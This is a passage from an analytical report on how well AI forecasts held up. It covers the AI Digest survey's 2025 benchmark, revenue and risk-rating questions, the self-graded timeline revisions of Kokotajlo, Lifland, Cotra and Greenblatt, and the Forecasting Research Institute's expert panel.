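The FrontierMath median of 40% combines these two groups. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30 points too low before the o3 announcement and around 10 points too high after it. The near-perfect overall forecast therefore depended on how many people happened to answer before the announcement. If the survey had opened a month later, the median would have been about 50%.

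Part of the later group's overestimate may come from the baseline. The 24% figure came from OpenAI's own testing, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. A forecaster who added an expected gain to 24% would have been about five points too high for that reason alone. Epoch AI's analyst thought he had also given o3 too much weight. In May 2025 he had written that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

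OpenAI also reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, and some respondents reasoned from that number. Binksmith and colleagues explain that the organizers did not count it because it was the best of five attempts at each problem, and the rules allowed only one. By their count, the record rose from 55% to 62% during December. A respondent who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of 16 points, slightly less than the 19 points the official record gained over the following year. That forecast was too high because the respondent overestimated how well AI systems already performed, rather than how fast they were improving. But others worked from the older figure of 55%, so this explains only some of the forecasts.

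The organizers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, because they did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. If respondents had forecast the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have predicted 72%, so the outdated baseline could account for about half of the 20-point miss.

### Reasons for the other errors

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many of them based their forecasts on how hard the problems were rather than on the trend in scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

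Respondents expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified for reasons that Epoch AI still finds sound. Coding problems suit reasoning models, companies work specifically to raise their scores on this benchmark, and scores on many benchmarks climb quickly after passing the halfway point. Epoch AI had no good explanation for why progress stopped near 81%. In its own tests, models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so a higher score seemed possible. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, also forecast too high a score. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario's forecast of 85% by mid-2025 with a best actual score of 74.5%.

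Some respondents saw OSWorld's tasks as engineering problems that more effort would solve, while others thought the tasks required good vision, a weakness of language models at the time. Much of OSWorld turned out to be doable without looking at the screen. The best system had scored 72.6% by the end of the year, about the same as the 72.4% scored by computer science students.

### Whether respondents knew how uncertain they were

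Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each numerical answer, and roughly a third did. The table shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
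| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated level. This is better calibration than the Hypermind crowd achieved on MATH and MMLU. However, everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same outcome, so the table represents seven tests of calibration, not 906. People who entered an interval may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

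### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39) and is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2.

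This weakens an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The post suggests that AI is "naively" on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and the crowd was about right on benchmarks. But respondents who expected it later did equally well on the same benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he regards benchmarks as a poor guide to how close it is.

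### OpenAI's risk levels

Four questions were about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's 2023 system for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Increase | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
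| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, though disputable |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result |

The first two ratings rose within months. Then, in April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework, stopped tracking persuasion, and changed how it tracked biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous. Epoch AI later recorded it as a "yes", judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original description of high risk.

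That decision largely determines how well the forecasts score. With the weapons question included, the median probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without it, the score is 0.14. Three questions are too few to establish skill either way.

A model qualified as high-risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or if it gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. If "yes" is correct, many respondents seem to have focused on the wrong criterion. They argued that new kinds of threat would be hard to produce, and Epoch AI agrees, but they did not expect models to meet the second criterion.

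### Public concern

The survey's last question was about a regular Gallup poll in which Americans name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave answers that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

Respondents were right that concern would increase, but they expected a rise of about 1.6 points and it rose by about 0.2. Those who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or safety worries to become major public issues within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most people chose a small round number. The category covers more than AI, so it measures concern about AI only roughly.

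### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Although respondents expected unusually fast progress, they underestimated revenue by a larger proportion than the answer to any other numerical question in the survey.

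Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the calendar year, which is far lower than annualized revenue in December when a company is growing quickly, but the written reasons mostly count against this explanation. If the three companies' revenue had grown at a constant rate from about $6.5 billion to $30.4 billion, the total for 2025 would have been about $15.5 billion, very close to the median forecast. However, of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine explicitly referred to annualized revenue, only two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Lifland adds that the background material gave annualized figures, so anyone who multiplied those by an expected growth rate would have reached an annualized forecast without thinking about the distinction.

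There is better evidence that an outdated baseline contributed to the miss. The background figures respondents saw added up to $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. By December, OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, for a total of roughly $6.5 billion with xAI's $0.1 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion baseline. The same multiple of $6.5 billion is $22 billion, so the old figure may explain about $6 billion of the $14.4 billion miss.

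The remaining $8 billion or so is growth that respondents did not expect. Many wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, in line with the recent past. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Extrapolating from the correct baseline at the 2024 rate would have given about $20 billion, which is closer than the crowd's forecast but still $10 billion too low.

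Many respondents also apparently discounted OpenAI's own projection, given in the background material, of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 as a whole. A straight line from $3.6 billion in August 2024 that averages $11.6 billion over 2025 ends the year at about $16 billion, which is what the crowd forecast for all three companies combined. People may reasonably distrust a company's projection of its own sales, but anyone who accepted this one should have forecast a total above $16 billion.

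Metaculus hosted the same question. The estimate there was $19.7 billion when only three people had forecast, and Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) gave $29.8 billion once 13 had. The second estimate is almost exactly right, but neither is dated, and companies' revenue reports during the year would have made the question much easier.

### The questions for 2026

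The second survey closed on January 25, 2026. It covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI assistance adds to what people can do). The organizers do not appear to have published the median forecasts, so nobody outside the project can yet compare respondents' forecasts for 2026 with their errors in 2025. All the questions have year-end deadlines, and none has formally resolved.

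Two of the new questions are about broader measures than a single benchmark score. One is the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks. The other is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. To calculate it, the organizers take the models that set a new record in the 12 months up to the latest record and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. Then

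doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

Using the whole line makes the result less dependent on one unusual measurement. If the record rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours in a year, it would have doubled almost twice, or about once every six months.

Manifold has markets on the same two questions, and their odds give some idea of what people expected. The odds reflect traders' views, not the survey's missing medians, and traders could keep revising them after the survey closed. In one undated copy of *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the odds imply a median of about 3.9 months. One trader calculated that the doubling time was 3.7 months when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. The odds on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 172.

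The time-horizon question has already become harder to compare with the forecasts. METR introduced a new version of its tasks, which raised its measurements for models from late 2025. A trader pointed out that a higher starting point makes growth during 2026 look slower, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the longer trend is faster on the new version than on the old one. The survey's rules allow for a successor version, but respondents who based their forecasts on the old measurements may prove more or less accurate for reasons unrelated to AI progress. METR added another strong model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on May 8, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, so the 3.7-month figure is also out of date.

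### Whether the revenue forecasts rose enough

Revenue offers the clearest test of whether forecasters learned, because the 2025 error was so large and the organizers had published it before the second survey closed. The 2026 median is missing, but respondents who corrected the baseline and otherwise repeated their 2025 reasoning would have forecast $103 billion for the end of 2026, which is 3.4 times $30.4 billion. That would have been too low, since You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion in late August.

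Respondents could have done better by extrapolating the two companies' faster combined growth in 2025, which gives about $140 billion. Epoch AI also estimated each company's growth separately, at about ten times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 times for OpenAI. Starting from roughly $9 billion and $21 billion, those rates give a total of about $160 billion. Even that could be too low, because combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then doubled again in about four months. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will end the year above $200 billion.

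When customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This difference raises the combined figure as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. You and Bye also warn that the dates and amounts in revenue reports are too uncertain for precise growth calculations.

If the survey's 2026 median is below $105 billion, respondents will have underestimated revenue for a second year, unless revenue falls before December. A median of $150 billion would show that they had raised their growth estimate as well as their baseline, but it might still be too low. Anyone could enter the new round, so even an accurate median would not show that the first round's respondents had improved.

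## Forecasters who grade and revise their own predictions

Crowd forecasts and surveys rarely show how one person's predictions change after earlier ones are scored. A few forecasters, however, publish predictions under their own names, grade them and then publish new ones. Four have done so since 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They read and comment on one another's work, so their revisions are not four independent pieces of evidence.

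### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which companies automate coding and then AI research itself during 2027. He and his coauthors included many numbers so that they could check them later. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published grades for the 2025 predictions. Each grade was an estimate of how fast the real figure had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. As a rough illustration, a leading AI company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, or about a third of the predicted pace.

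Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depends on the weighting. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of these were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. The authors did not want one subject to dominate the grade, so they averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%.

Coding benchmarks were one of the main disappointments, because scores on SWE-bench Verified had hardly risen by mid-2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The AI Digest crowd's revenue forecast missed by much more.

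One of the lowest grades was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. An article on the blog Second Thoughts notes that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and argues that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores, data center construction and similar metrics, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The scenario's forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the predicted level, and that uplift scored badly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. Nobody observes uplift directly, so its grade can change when the forecasters revise their estimates, even if actual uplift hasn't changed.

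In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own calculations. Progress had not necessarily sped up since the first grading, because the group had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly, and the late-2025 computing-power predictions, which had scored fairly well. Its largest error in the new grading was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll it chose.

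A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the authors expected too much. According to the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario placed it in March 2027. Expecting an event in about five years instead of two amounts to predicting progress at 40% of the scenario's pace or less. By that rough measure, AI advanced faster in 2025 than Lifland's median implied, since progress was graded at 65% of the scenario's pace.

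### The wrong curve on a graph

The forecasters' grade for time horizons depends on which forecast counts as the original. The graph they shared when *AI 2027* was published showed how METR's 80% time horizon might grow, but its curve contained an error. The actual time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

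The same measurements therefore show either that progress was a third slower than forecast or that it was almost exactly on schedule. The first grade is fairer to readers, who had only the graph they saw to rely on, while the second is a better test of the model's reasoning. The authors published both and added that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, its grade would have been between the two.

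### When AI will automate coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when companies will have an automated coder. They define this as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. During 2025 their median dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
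| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | About 2027, when writing began | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The superhuman coder of 2025 was a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The forecasters also did not settle until August 2026 whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government restrictions. They then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

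In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the earlier dates. METR had released a new version of its tasks, new models had continued the fast recent trend, and both authors now expected time horizons to double more quickly. Coding agents had also become much more popular, with Anthropic's Claude Code reaching $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after release.

Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. His median moved by roughly a year and a half in total, so more than a third of the revision may have come from his opinion of a single model. Lifland's date moved by about as much without that change.

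For the August forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which the authors liked best, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part of the speedup that AI adds, grows exponentially. If the uplift is now U, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of V, and the added part doubles every d months, then

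months until an automated coder = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. But the result is very sensitive to the current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value, the formula gives about 44 months and a date in 2030.

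All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than Anthropic's employee surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

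In 2025 the group's model produced a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems with the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate and that he was glad he had made the adjustment. Drawing on that experience, he again set his forecast later than the model's, but by a smaller margin because the new model was better tested.

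### The revisions of November 2026

Less than three months later, he concluded from a new METR report that even his adjusted dates were much too late. METR had spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

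Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They start from METR's main benchmark estimate of 1.9 and count 80% of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 by November, so if the estimate is right, the outcome was above the 96th percentile of that forecast.

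All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's median was about 2030. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, though the authors also extrapolated several other trends. One trend, based on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, pointed to mid-2028, later than most of the others.

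The 1.7 figure is much less certain than a benchmark score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI's contribution is only a factor of about 1.3, which would have surprised the August forecasters much less. Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is best because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

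The report also reversed a finding from the first grading of *AI 2027*. Uplift was then far behind the scenario, but Lifland and his colleagues now put the AI-driven speedup, a closely related quantity, five months ahead of it. AI may really have begun to accelerate research sharply during 2026. But both estimates are of something hard to measure, so at least part of the reversal could be measurement error.

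### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra registered her 2025 forecasts through the AI Digest survey in December 2024 and reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a large jump by o3 about a week after she made her forecast. She had underestimated the three AI companies' annualized revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion and which reached $30.5 billion.

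Like other respondents, she probably multiplied the survey's outdated 2024 figure by a growth factor, about 3.8 in her forecast. Multiplying a friend's estimate of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 by the same factor gives $24 billion, so the survey's low starting figure may explain about half of her error.

Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described the median as about a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the earlier $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. By late August, You and Bye's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached her median. If the year ends at $200 billion, the result will be 1.8 times her median, the same proportional miss as in 2025, but well inside her range.

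She also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. In January the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Continuing the trend since 2019 would have given slightly less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, the record had moved more than halfway to Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year in a few weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" and raised her guess to over 100 hours, if METR could measure a time horizon that long.

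The measurement alone was too uncertain to justify such a large revision. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely better than the previous record, to 66 hours, already past Cotra's 80th percentile for December. She put more weight on what Opus 4.6 had done. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would have taken a person weeks or months.

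Her January median implied that the time horizon would double about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown from 12 hours in February to 48 by December. So about half of her revision, measured in doublings, came from the new starting point and half from expecting faster growth. Her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 barely changed. In January it was 10%, which other forecasters told her seemed a bit high. After the Opus 4.6 result, she again thought 10% was about right.

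If the final result is above 40 hours, Cotra will have overestimated most benchmarks in 2025 and then badly underestimated time horizons in 2026. That would resemble overcorrection, but the questions covered different tests in each year. METR may not have a reliable figure to report. In her March review, written after she joined METR, Cotra warned that her colleagues might struggle to create enough long tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year.

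METR's November report shifted Cotra's views further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that Anthropic had apparently already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

### Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts before and after Opus 4.6

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he lowered these to about 15% and 45% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

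He did this even though time horizons had grown faster in 2025 than in earlier years. At the start of the year he had taken seriously the possibility of much faster progress, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but that had not happened. Several companies had also completed very large training runs without a dramatic jump in ability. He thought that full automation before 2028 would now probably require a breakthrough. A reader asked whether he was concluding too much from a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

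After GPT-5, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and to reach two weeks of work (80 hours) around the start of 2028. Working backward at that rate gives about five hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was slightly above his trend. METR had changed its tasks since the forecast, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that his forecast was too low.

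He reached the same conclusion. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. His headline figure of just under 30% was for a slightly easier milestone. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations. He thought this might be ordinary variation on its own, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when the systems could easily test their own work.

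He identified a specific mistake behind his earlier forecast. He had expected the time horizon on such easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be around 20 times as long. He had overlooked that easy checking both helps companies train models on these tasks and lets a model keep testing and correcting its own work as it goes. He also listed evidence against short timelines, especially that models still showed poor judgment and that their judgment was improving more slowly than their other skills.

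Greenblatt described his probabilities as unstable and said he had moved toward later dates over the previous week simply by thinking more. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers again and decided he was close to Lifland.

He seems to have underestimated progress again later in 2026. He had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the AI blogger thezvi.

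### Sensible updating or overreaction

Greenblatt's probability for the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and back to about 26%. In hindsight, he would have done about as well to leave it at 25%. But the reversal need not have been a mistake if the evidence from GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 really did point in opposite directions.

Statisticians can distinguish sensible updating from overreaction if they have enough forecasts. Let p be the probability that someone gives to an event by a fixed date. The product p(1 − p) measures the person's uncertainty, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If no one can predict the direction of the revisions, then on average, over many questions,

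sum of squared revisions = fall in p(1 − p)

If a forecaster overreacts to each release, the sum of their squared revisions will be larger than the fall in their uncertainty, and if they react too slowly, it will be smaller. The squares of Greenblatt's two revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. That fits overreaction, but a sensible forecaster is also quite likely to produce a single sequence like this.

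The AI Futures Project accepts a similar standard. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should make the group more certain about when an automated coder would arrive, one of the forecasters replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". He added that uncertainty could still easily rise in a particular year, especially if progress was slower than expected.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three revisions in the same direction could mean that they were adjusting too slowly, but this would happen by chance one time in four. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that forecasters should not have needed METR's report to change their minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence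 in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

A reader of the April update inferred that its authors' forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed, and the authors agreed that this was basically correct. Such impressions are hard to check, but if forecasters stated before each release what result they expected and how far a better or worse one would move their dates, readers could see whether they later moved the dates further than planned.

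All four people also rely heavily on the same sources, particularly METR's measurements and accounts of work inside AI companies. Frequent updating will not help if those sources are misleading, as Naam argues they are in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. According to data from OpenAI, the length of real internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Much real work, unlike benchmark tasks, lacks clear answers that a computer can check. METR likewise limits its estimate of doubled progress to well-specified tasks.

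The verdict for all four forecasters is "no measurable change" because none has yet completed two comparable rounds of resolved forecasts, though each has explained past errors in more detail than any of the crowds did. Cotra will be the first to have a second round of results, since her 2026 forecasts come due on December 31. The new dates from Kokotajlo and Lifland come due by the end of 2027, but if companies or governments deliberately slow development, a missed date would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

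## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since 2025

Few forecasters publicly grade their own predictions, and those who do all follow AI unusually closely. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has collected forecasts about once a month from a much larger group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It plans to continue for at least three years. Because the same people answer each time and some questions have short deadlines, LEAP could eventually show whether individual experts learn from their errors. So far, the institute has repeated one question and has early results on a few others.

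### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys, or waves: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

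The institute drew most of the experts from lists of about 4,000 people, and roughly 7% of those listed took part. About 28% of participants had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to the overrepresented groups, and says the correction barely changes the results. However, weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. For example, if the company employees who found time for a monthly survey expect slower progress than their colleagues, giving their answers more weight won't remove that bias.

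Expert responses fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only by another 4% in the third.

### How the surveys work

Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scoring rules, and for good written explanations.

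Panelists give a probability for each event. For quantities, they usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which will let the institute check each panelist's calibration. On the questions that asked for percentiles in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's answer accounted for the other 49%.

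The institute also gives panelists background figures, which can go out of date. It told them that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure panelists saw but only a little over four times the revised midpoint. An old baseline also lowered many of the AI Digest survey's revenue forecasts.

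### The first repeated question

In the first wave, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Each step up the scale stands for a much larger impact, roughly as on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events that change the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

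Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10. If pₖ is the probability someone gives to level k, then

expected level = 5p₅ + 6p₆ + 7p₇ + 8p₈ + 9p₉ + 10p₁₀

The institute asked again in the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, about nine months after the first answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters:

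| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 would raise a person's answer by 0.20. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and their second answer was almost the same as the experts' first. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17.

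The averages combine revisions in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If these shares describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made a large upward revision and 29 a large downward one. If large revisions were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this favorable to upward revisions would occur about one time in nine. This is only a rough check, because smaller revisions also contributed to the averages.

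Many people also changed their minds about which outcome was most likely. The most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in the first wave, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in the eighth, with 43%. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

Even after 2040, nobody will be able to say whether this updating made the forecasts more accurate. According to Murphy and colleagues, the institute will never resolve the question because judging AI's impact is inherently subjective. Panelists could win a prize for a thoughtful explanation, but not for an accurate forecast.

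### When the panel expects general AI

The institute also asked about AGI in the eighth wave. It defined AGI as an AI system that is on sale and can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

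These dates leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Adjusting for that gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This forecast combines separate medians, so it may not match any one expert's view. Metaculus users expected their stricter version of general AI around 2030 to 2033. Their definition includes robotic skills but does not require a system to beat top professionals in every office job, so the gap of two decades or more partly reflects different questions.

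The AGI forecasts cannot be tested yet because their deadlines are too far away, and the panel's opinion will decide whether AGI has arrived. A skeptical panel might still refuse to call a system AGI years after it met the definition.

### How a share of panelists became a probability

An earlier question about the panel's future opinion caused a public dispute. The first wave described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In "slow" progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In "rapid" progress, it can outperform any freelance programmer, write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days, weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

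The survey had asked something else, namely what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this matters. Let p be someone's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Their best forecast of the share is

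s = pa + (1 − p)b

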